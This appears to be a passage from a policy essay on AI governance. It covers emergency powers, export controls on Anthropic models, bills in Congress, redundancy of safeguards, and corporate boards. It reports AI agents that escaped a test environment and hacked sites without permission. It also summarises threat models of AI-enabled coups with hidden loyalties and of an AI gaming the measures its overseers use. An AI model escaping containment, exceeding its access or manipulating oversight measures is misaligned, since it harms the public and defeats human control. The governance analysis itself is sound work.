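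The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

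Critics suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The two had been fighting since February over the military's use of Anthropic's models, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system. Others thought Anthropic had brought the restrictions on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quoted the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

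Some people who distrusted the government still defended it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, acknowledged that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

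The Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 30, and the models returned on July 1. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) describes this as the end of an 18-day standoff. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

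A single department declared the danger, issued the order and decided when to lift it. Its power had no end date, and no legislature had to vote. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, a week before the department withdrew the requirement, so a court had little time to act.

The government continued to influence releases afterwards. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration reportedly finalized its voluntary framework in August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. The Center for American Progress warned that secret rules could let a president give his own party's committee early access to a new model and deny it to the other party's.

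### Three proposals in Congress

The three bills in Congress that the example agency resembles would write a power over releases into law. Hashim and colleagues compared the bills as they stood on December 4.

| Proposal | Control over models | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | The government may block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
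| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | A company needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Would in effect put the administration's current practice into law |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | The government may block dangerous models and require limits on how fast abilities grow | Evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm that models do to third parties against their developers' intentions |

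A regulator under the MONITOR Act could ban a model by doing nothing, as with the example agency's dormant rule. If a regulator only had the power to block models, understaffing could lead it to let a dangerous one through.

All three would place the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter. A statute could still change how that department behaves. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to subject any restriction on a model to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override, whichever law officials use to impose it. This would close the gap that South Africa's government used.

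None of the three would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act of July aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's November version set a federal minimum instead. In the same week, California unveiled proposals that included emergency shutdowns, as reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If both levels of government get shutdown powers, someone will have to decide what a company does when the federal government orders it to keep a model running for the country's cyber defenses and California orders it to stop.

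### Who knew about the escaped agents

The power to approve or block releases would not by itself deal with a model that escapes before release. The OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face hack, disclosed in July, had escaped from a test environment. They roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

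In other cases, the authorities or the public heard late, if at all. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a software library service. The company has not disclosed whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about which incidents the law covers may partly explain this. Also in May, OpenAI's agents took over a German website. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the takeover for weeks before it became public in September.

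Lieu was a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that followed the Hugging Face hack, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill would require developers to build in a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems on orders from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. An objection in CyberScoop was that fixing the problem would not be so simple. A switch inside the developer's systems may well fail to reach a copy running somewhere else.

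The government moved fastest in June, in response to a weakness whose seriousness was disputed, but it had no comparable procedure ready when models broke into other people's computers. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concluded that the government needs mandatory reports, authority to investigate, and defined response capabilities before the next major incident.

### What loss-of-control plans ask for

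Several groups have drafted plans for a loss of control over AI. RAND researchers stress institutions and readiness, including coordination among the many organizations involved, and one RAND study examined drastic options such as shutting down the internet. China's national emergency response plan, revised in early 2025, lists AI security among the risks officials should prepare for. Including a risk in a general plan can lead officials to prepare for it, but does not settle who may order a shutdown.

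The plans disagree about what loss of control means, which matters a great deal if a law uses the term as a trigger. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, quote a Senate bill whose definition includes a system that behaves contrary to its programming. Read literally, this would cover an ordinary software fault. They propose three degrees instead:

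- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

Emergency powers are for bounded failures. An agency can handle a deviation with its ordinary powers, and no one could use emergency powers after extinction. Stix and colleagues ask governments to prepare emergency plans that are easy to put into effect, and to limit in advance where AI systems operate and what those systems are permitted to do.

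Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, matches the response to the cause of the incident. In an accidental case, such as many trading agents setting one another off, the trouble stops when someone breaks the connection between them. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading in a falling stock market, can do this quickly and reset afterwards. In an adversarial case, where the AI works against the people trying to stop it, officials need increasingly severe steps, from closer monitoring and isolating particular systems to cutting off computing power, networks and finally electricity.

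A legislature can reasonably let machines trip a breaker if doing so causes little damage and the breaker resets in minutes. Cutting off a region's electricity could kill people who depend on medical equipment, so senior officials who answer to voters should make that decision. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the plan, but someone has to judge which kind of incident is occurring before choosing the response.

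Gruetzemacher also warns that officials must remove the threat before they relax containment, because hidden copies of the AI could start up again. This conflicts with the fixed time limits that protect people from a permanent emergency, since an order could expire while copies survive, allowing the crisis to restart.

### Powers already on the shelf

The think tank Chatham House argues that governments in a crisis mostly activate existing mechanisms rather than invent new ones. It cites an amendment on refrigerant gases that American-led negotiators had drafted years before countries agreed on it at Kigali in 2016. For AI, Chatham House recommends emergency powers that would let officials demand data quickly and restrict systems temporarily. These powers would have defined triggers, limits set by the courts and strict transparency.

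The June order supports the argument. Officials had no law for withdrawing a dangerous AI model, so they used one for controlling exports. Their ban on foreign users did not suit a concern about hacking, because an American could have used the same technique. If a legislature doesn't write a law for this purpose, the next official will probably use whatever law is available.

Another danger is that laws passed during a crisis often outlast it. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and ended it two years later only after moving several of its powers into ordinary law. When the statute behind US export controls expired in August 2001, presidents used emergency authority to keep the controls in force, renewing a national emergency every year until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. Officials had come to rely on these powers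 and found it easier to renew them than to do without, so nobody had to plot to keep them.

### An emergency clause for the example agency

The designers can draft a narrow clause while no particular company is in trouble:

1. The power applies only if an AI system is causing deaths or the loss of an essential service, or will probably do so within days, and the agency's ordinary powers would be too slow.
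2. The director requests an emergency in writing, and the head of government declares it. If the head of government cannot respond within two hours, the director may act alone for 24 hours.
3. The director may order a developer or computing provider to stop running a named model, disconnect it, preserve its records and admit inspectors.
4. The director may not take over a model, give it to anyone else or dictate its political content. The courts stay open, and nobody may dissolve the legislature or postpone an election.
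5. An order must cover every model that the agency knows to pose the same danger, or explain in writing why it does not.
6. The emergency ends after seven days unless the legislature extends it by a majority for 30 days. Each further 30 days takes 60 percent. A simple majority can end it at any time.
7. The agency publishes each order, with reasons, within a day. A judge cleared to see secret evidence hears the company and rules within five days. A committee with an opposition majority sees the same evidence.
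8. No official may use another law to withdraw a model for the same reason.

The clause covers only computers. If containing a model required cutting off electricity, the government would have to use its general emergency law, which would involve the wider debate that such a step deserves.

Later extensions need a 60 percent vote, rather than the 80 percent Ackerman proposes, because a real loss of control could last for months. The statute should treat any model withdrawn under the clause as a new release, so that a dangerous model does not automatically return to use when the time limit expires. The director could still block it after the emergency under the ordinary power, which requires a written finding and allows a normal appeal.

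The designers had also held back a 60-day extension for unfinished tests, which needs no declared emergency, until they could write limits for it. The director should be able to use the extension only once per model, and should have to publish reasons, treat similar models alike and face a quick hearing.

If this clause had governed the June dispute, officials would have had to put their evidence in writing and argue that Fable would probably cause deaths or a major outage within days. They would also have had to explain why GPT-5.5 stayed available. Even then, an 18-day ban would have needed a vote on the seventh day.

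The clause would have helped much less with the Hugging Face hack, because no one can declare an emergency without knowing about it. The statute should require a developer to notify the agency within hours whenever its model acts on a computer without permission, even if no one has shown serious harm. Developers would then have less room to argue about definitions while an agent was still acting without permission.

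The second signature is the weakest part. The head of government nominated the director, and in a country where he or she could also dismiss the director at will, the two signatures would not be independent. The ban on using other laws also lasts only as long as the legislature is willing to keep it.

### How abuse would show

The agency should publish the test results of similar models, with dangerous details removed, so that anyone can check whether an order stopped one company's product over a result that its rivals' models also had. One such order might be an honest mistake, but several in a row, all against companies whose owners back the opposition, would be hard to explain that way.

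The conditions for lifting an order can also show why it was issued. A demand to fix a security fault fits the danger, unlike a demand to accept a military contract, dismiss a critic or share the model with the governing party. The committee should see every condition, including those a company has already accepted, because a company losing money each day may accept almost any condition.

Repeated short emergencies are another sign. A government that expected to lose the vote on day seven could end the emergency on day six and declare a new one on day eight. The legislature can prevent this by treating any new emergency declared over the same model within a year as an extension of the first.

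Officials can avoid all of these checks by phoning the company instead of issuing an order. After watching a competitor lose its main product for 18 days, a developer will probably agree to an informal request, and a judge will have no order to review. The statute should require officials to put any request to delay or withdraw a model in writing and publish it within 30 days. If developers keep postponing releases at the government's request but officials publish no requests, the committee should call officials and developers to testify.

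## Keeping one failure from disabling every safeguard

The example agency's emergency clause normally requires signatures from both the director and the head of government, but requiring both adds little protection if the head of government can dismiss the director at will. Many safeguards that look separate share a weakness like this. When one event disables several of them at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

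### What an extra check is worth

Redundancy means having more than one way to do the same job. Suppose the developer's safety team, the agency's engineers and an outside laboratory each check every model, and each misses 10 percent of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss one in a thousand dangerous models (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

If there is also a 5 percent chance that something defeats all three checks together, and their failures are independent in the other 95 percent of cases, the chance that all three fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent. That is roughly fifty times the 0.1 percent for independent failures alone. All three could fail together if, for instance, they use the same published test and the model recognizes it.

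A fourth check of the same quality would lower that figure only to 5.01 percent, while halving the chance of the shared failure would lower it to 2.6 percent. Nobody knows the true numbers for a real agency. Still, designers should probably look for what their existing checks have in common before adding another.

### The case for duplication and the case against it

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau defended having two offices do the same job, which reformers of public administration have often treated as waste. Landau had been on an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could steer by other means, and he argued that governments need backups too. A government with one channel for each task stops working when that channel breaks, whereas one with overlapping channels may carry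 on. He thought the US Constitution provided this kind of redundancy through its two chambers, separate courts, and state and federal governments, but redundancy helps only if the parts can fail separately.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, but Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that adding them might make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his three reasons. An added part can cause a failure that destroys the others, people who know they have a backup may do less, and people who feel safer may take more risks.

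Sagan used aircraft engines to illustrate how an added part can destroy the rest. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and bring the plane down. Sagan assumed that 40 percent of engine failures would be destructive in this way. Suppose each engine also had a 10 percent chance of failing on any flight, which is unrealistically high but makes the effect easy to see. A plane with one engine would crash on 10 percent of flights, a plane with two engines on 8.2 percent, with three on 11.5 percent, and with four on 15.1 percent. Boeing used a similar analysis in deciding to give its 777 two engines.

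An extra guard at a nuclear site is also another person whom terrorists might recruit. Similarly, each outside laboratory that receives a copy of a dangerous AI model may find a fault that others missed, but it is also one more place from which a spy could steal the model. Laboratories could avoid the extra copies by running their tests on the developer's sealed network, but every tester would then depend on the developer's equipment.

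Sagan blamed overconfidence for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers feared that cold weather would stop a rubber seal in a booster rocket from closing. Managers who had supported a postponement changed their minds when an official reminded them that there was a second seal, but the cold impaired both, so the second gave little protection. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead blamed NASA's rules and engineering culture, which accepted risky flights unless someone could prove them extremely unsafe. Both explanations could be partly right.

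In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three reasons. Infiltration was enough to make extra hiring backfire, because managers could not supervise the larger force. Shirking made this worse. Overconfidence alone did not cause a failure, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. A simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions. At least one critic also thought Sagan had exaggerated the dangers of redundancy.

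Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer removing a hazard or loosening the connections that let it spread. They argue that air traffic control is safe because it divides the sky into sectors and keeps planes far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. For AI, keeping an untested model off hospital computers may improve safety more than reviewing it a fourth time.

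### Safeguards that fail for different reasons

Federations need to stop national and state governments from taking one another's powers. In *The Robust Federation*, Bednar (2009) argues that courts, political parties and voters protect a federation best in combination because they cover different offenses, punish to different degrees and fail in different circumstances. For example, a court may strike down one clear breach of the law, while voters may react to a slow accumulation of lawful changes.

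In the book's chapter *Redundancy*, Bednar points out that a safeguard can react too often as well as too rarely. Adding safeguards helps only with the second problem. If any one of three independent reviewers can block a release, and each wrongly blocks 5 percent of safe models, together they will wrongly block about 14 percent. Companies and their customers may then lose patience with the arrangement.

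Federal systems can slow leaders who try to concentrate power but do not reliably stop them, according to *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026), a summary of work by the legal scholar James Gardner. States resist best when the constitution protects their powers and local voters elect their leaders. They resist poorly when they depend on the central government for money, or when it controls the courts. Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman (2023) emphasize the state officials who run elections, police the streets and prosecute crimes, because the federal government cannot remove them even in an emergency.

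Party loyalty can undo this separation. Bednar told a meeting of state legislators in October 2025 that federalism's effect on polarization depends on how nationalized politics has become and whether people have loyalties besides their party (Ford School of Public Policy, *Can federalism help overcome polarization?*, 2026). If voters treat every election as the same national contest, one landslide can give a single party the presidency, the legislature and most of the states.

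### AI laws that fail gracefully

Engineers say a system degrades gracefully if it can lose a part and still do its job, as when an airplane lands after an engine fails. In May 2026, Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* applied the idea to AI law. Its main example of a brittle policy was President Biden's executive order on AI, which relied heavily on federal agencies to set standards and collect reports. President Trump rescinded the order in his first week back in office. Many of the order's measures were separate on paper, but they shared a legal basis that a single presidential action could remove.

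One example of a sturdier design is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill described in Asterisk. Most existing whistleblower laws protect employees who report lawbreaking, but an engineer who sees a model behave dangerously in a test may have nothing illegal to report. The bill would also protect people who report a reasonable belief that a company has left a security weakness in its AI or ignored a substantial and specific danger to the public.

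An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to a federal court. A hostile department could therefore delay a complaint but could not block it by doing nothing. As Asterisk acknowledges, the department could still rush out a badly reasoned decision before the deadline, though it would at least have to state its position publicly.

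The 180-day rule protects the employee better than it protects the public. A company could release the model in question, and perhaps its successor, before a court heard the case. The legislature would need to create a faster channel for the warning itself, for example by requiring the agency to investigate within days.

Asterisk also proposes giving Congress its own technical experts again. Congress had them from 1972 until 1995, when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment. A second proposal would give state attorneys general and courts technical help through a network based at the Federal Trade Commission. This would make the states less independent of the president than it appears to, because the president can now dismiss the commission's members at will.

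Asterisk acknowledges that spreading out authority can slow a later administration that wants to adopt a good policy quickly, and that some states will experiment badly, but still prefers dispersed power while the risks are poorly understood. Dispersed power is reasonable for investigations and standards, where a few months may not matter much, but it is a poor choice for disconnecting an escaped model. The example agency's emergency clause requires approval only from the director and the head of government to disconnect one, or from the director alone for 24 hours if the head of government cannot respond. Judges and legislators review the order within days.

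### What the example agency's safeguards share

Designers can look for common causes of failure by asking the same questions about every safeguard. The table shows this for five people or bodies that might stop a dangerous release by the example agency's developers.

| Safeguard | Who chooses its members | Who pays | Where its facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | The head of government and the legislature | The legislature | The companies and the agency's tests |
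| Outside laboratory | Its own board | The agency | Tests of models that the companies supply |
| Oversight committee | The parties in the legislature | The legislature | The director and the companies |
| Judge | The head of government and the legislature | The legislature | Evidence from both sides |
| Employee who comes forward | The company | The company | What he or she sees at work |

A budget deadlock could stop the director, the laboratory and the committee within months. A company that supplied a harmless version of its model for testing might mislead everyone except its own employee. That employee is a valuable safeguard, despite being on the company's payroll, because he or she does not rely on the company's official account of the model.

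The designers could fund the laboratory through a fee on developers, set by law for several years at a time, and give the committee its own engineers. Inspectors could take the model directly from the company's servers instead of accepting a copy. Finding independent experts may be harder. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) warns that leading universities increasingly depend on AI companies for computing power and research credits.

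### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether courts can act as an outside check when the government penalizes an AI company. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to MeriTalk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth soon labeled it a supply-chain risk. The label restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defense contractors doing Pentagon work.

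Hegseth issued two designations under two statutes. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, this put the dispute before two courts, which disagreed.

| Stage | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | Suspended one designation on March 26, 2026 | Refused on April 8 to suspend the other |
| Later ruling | Found the designation unlawful on August 27 | Upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25 |

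Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after labeling it a risk, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage.

The judges in Washington gave the military more latitude. MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026) reports that in April they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains what it needs. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September the majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude a security risk under the statute.

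The government reasonably argues that an army should not have to depend on a supplier that decides which lawful missions to support, but the Pentagon could have solved that by ending its own contract, without restricting other contractors. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling gave him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

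The courts were a partial check. One court suspended a designation within weeks, although its final ruling took more than five months. The other designation stayed in force throughout. The government benefited from redundancy, because Anthropic had to defeat both designations to escape the restrictions. If Anthropic had a 50% chance in each case and the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 25% chance of winning both. The Commerce Department then used a third law to force the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June.

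The example agency's emergency clause already forbids officials from using another law to withdraw a model for the same reason. The designers could extend this rule to government purchasing. They could also require officials who act against one company under several laws to defend all the orders in a single court.

### Boards, trusts and dismissed researchers

A company board's formal powers can also depend on other people's cooperation. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

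Critics of OpenAI see the board's dismissal of Altman as a safety check that failed the first time anyone used it. Others think the directors acted rashly, explained themselves badly, and lost to employees with a legitimate grievance. A law firm that later reviewed the episode concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. On either view, the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last, because the company needed its staff and Microsoft's money.

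When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26 percent and kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. At first, the two boards had almost the same members, so if the corporation's directors had approved a dangerous release, nearly the same people would have decided whether to remove them. The nonprofit also has a safety committee that can halt releases, and its chair did not sit on the corporation's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions for the restructuring, so officials whom OpenAI did not choose also have some oversight.

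Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees can choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority, and they select their own successors. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This allows the company to repair a badly designed trust, but stockholders who would lose money from a long pause could also remove the power to impose one, if enough of them agreed.

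Employees and outside evaluators are another layer of safeguards, and a company can weaken both with one decision. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

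The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

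The public accounts do not settle who is right. A company has to be able to protect its secrets, and an outside evaluator learns much less if employees are afraid to talk to it. The two sides needed someone outside OpenAI who could see the confidential evidence. Under the whistleblower bill's timetable, a complaint filed on the day of the dismissals could not have reached a federal court until April 2027.

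### Constitutions that companies write for themselves

In January 2026 Anthropic published a revised "constitution" for Claude, a document about how the model should behave. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. The political economist Andy Hall argues in Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) that this does not constrain the company, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can change it at any time. Anthropic could even retrain Claude to approve of whatever the company did. Hall also thinks OpenAI's Model Spec and Google's AI Principles do not bind their makers, though he credits OpenAI with avoiding the word "constitution".

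Hall compares Anthropic's leaders to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who abolished torture and favored religious tolerance but whose values did not bind his successors. By contrast, after 1688 English kings needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of their loans. They obeyed these limits largely because Parliament funded the state and could threaten to remove a king who broke them. Madison similarly hoped that officials' ambition would make them defend their own offices against one another.

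As a first step, Hall proposes an external board of five to seven people with a contractual right to see safety tests and internal deliberations. The board could delay a release by 90 days, either by its own vote or after an employee petition. In response to the objection that a company accepting such limits alone will fall behind, Hall suggests that Anthropic could promise to accept outside review with the power to halt releases once OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept the same.

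Hall models outside enforcement on Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts. Stanger uses the same board as a warning. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking program and rewrote its speech rules without consulting the board. The board's irrevocable funding had protected its budget but not its influence, because it had no right to review some important decisions before Meta made them. A contract for Hall's board would therefore have to list the decisions that need the board's consent and forbid the company to shorten that list on its own.

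Stanger makes the same criticism of a plan that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. The plan would create an American standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates stockbrokers. The criticism is less convincing here because FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must approve its rules, whereas no government agency oversees Meta's board.

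### Leaders who no longer need willing staff

OpenAI's employees decided the 2023 dispute because the company could not run without them. Governments and armies also depend on the people who work in them, which is why Fisher worries about automating these institutions. For example, most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, which limits what a commander planning a coup can do.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help someone seize power. A leader could replace officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people trust. Or a small group could keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan and carry out a takeover.

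The change could also come gradually. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) examine how agencies might automate decisions that now depend on officials' judgment. They fear that AI could make the state despotic, or make companies and other groups so powerful that the state could no longer govern them. A simple ban on government AI would reduce the first danger but increase the second.

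Resignations, strikes and leaks are much weaker checks on a leader when government work is automated. Court rulings are too, if the president's software carries them out. A legislature can preserve some of this check by requiring several people to approve each arrest or use of force. But if a leader needs fifty people instead of fifty thousand, it is much easier to find ones who will always say yes.

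Elections run by state officials could survive longer, because the president cannot dismiss those officials. Divided control of data centers might also survive, since even obedient software needs computers to run on. Fisher would give the legislature and the courts AI to oversee the executive, which could help too if it came from a different developer and ran on different computers. If everyone used the same model, one hidden loyalty in it could disable both the president's staff and the people watching them.

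### Overseers who cannot understand what they oversee

Even with separate AI systems, people would still have to judge which system was telling the truth. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those who are governed have roughly similar minds. Citizens may know less than a central banker, but they can follow the banker's explanation if they make the effort.

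Rost examines what would happen without that similarity by imagining a superintelligent AI with a limited public role, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. People could override the AI, and its authority would end unless they renewed it. Rost even assumes the AI tries to do its job. The table lists the six dimensions on which Rost judges this arrangement.

| Dimension | Question | What a solution would need |
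|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens understand and accept the reasons for its decisions? | New political theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and face consequences? | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | Can citizens effectively contest what it does? | New political theory |
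| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | Better institutional design |
| Resilience | Can the rest of the system carry on if it fails? | Better institutional design |

Rost finds that the failures in legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience come from the arrangement itself rather than from gaps in current technology. The most important finding for designers is that checks that are now independent would start to fail together. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace its governors. These checks work because someone outside the bank can judge its performance. If no one can judge an AI's work, explanations, hearings and penalties all become unreliable.

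One objection is that the result is circular. The tests come from democratic theory, under which citizens should understand their rulers, so a ruler defined as beyond understanding must fail them. Rost replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely pass the accountability test, while a sentencing algorithm partly fails the legitimacy test. This is only a partial answer, because people can understand all of those institutions in principle. Rost's better reply is to ask whether each failure shows a problem with the imagined AI or a limit of the theory, which avoids assuming that the theory is right. Another objection is that the verdict is obvious. Rost answers that intuition alone would not separate the problems a better design might solve from those that need new theory.

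People can also check some results without understanding how anyone reached them. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, for example. Rost accepts that judging an AI by its results is the most promising approach, but warns that an AI could learn to influence the measures if it understood them better than its overseers did. An AI's role should therefore stay within areas where people can check the outcome independently. Several AI systems could watch one another, as Rost suggests, though systems with similar training might make the same mistakes.

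This failure would affect all of the example agency's expert safeguards, because the engineers, the outside laboratory, the committee and the judge would all misunderstand the same model. Simpler safeguards, such as a sealed network, a limit on computing power, or an approval that lapses unless people renew it, would last longer because they do not require anyone to follow the AI's reasoning. They would also hold back harmless models, and someone would still have to check that the network was really sealed. The agency's ordinary 90-day rule depends on the engineers understanding the model, because it lets a company release one that they have not understood in time. A safer rule would keep such a model on the sealed network until the engineers understood it.

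## Planning how the arrangement changes, expires or breaks down

Most laws stay in force when a legislature does nothing, but an approval with an expiry date lapses unless people renew it. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 6, 1789, Jefferson argued that every law and constitution should lapse in the same way, because he thought the dead had no right to bind the living.

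Jefferson worked out the term from a French table of deaths. At the table's death rates, half of the people aged 21 or over when a law passed would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He wanted the same limit for public debts.

He expected the reply that people could repeal a law they disliked. He argued that repeal was not as good as an end date, because voters cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. With an end date, the law's supporters have to overcome those obstacles to renew it, instead of its opponents having to overcome them to repeal it.

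Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, answered in February 1790 that the obstacles that can save a bad law from repeal can also stop a legislature from renewing a good one in time. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so property would lose value as those laws neared expiry, and people would fight over what should replace them. A constitution with an end date might leave the country without a government for a while. Some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invader, also benefit people not yet born. Madison preferred to assume that people who do not object to an existing law consent to it. He admitted that this assumption was dangerous but expected good institutions to control the danger more easily than the problems of expiry.

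Even a reliable legislature would sometimes miss a renewal deadline. If it renewed a useful law on time nine times out of ten, the law would have only a 59 percent chance of getting through five deadlines without lapsing. Designers therefore have to judge whether a bad rule that stays in force because nobody acts would do more harm than a good rule that lapses for the same reason. The answer can differ between clauses of the same AI law.

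### How long constitutions last

Jefferson and Madison had little experience of written constitutions to draw on. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced 792 constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006 and found an average lifespan of 17 years, close to Jefferson's 19. It estimates that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and only 19 percent reach 50. The average was 32 years in Western Europe and about 12 in Latin America.

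Coups, defeats in war and domestic unrest shortened constitutions' lives, but design also mattered. Constitutions lasted longer where courts could interpret them and, in democracies, where voters or an elected convention had approved them. Longer texts survived slightly better than short ones, although the researchers had expected detail to make a constitution rigid. Ginsburg and Melton later suggested in *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014) that drafters who can agree on details already trust one another, and that specific promises give powerful groups a reason to defend the text.

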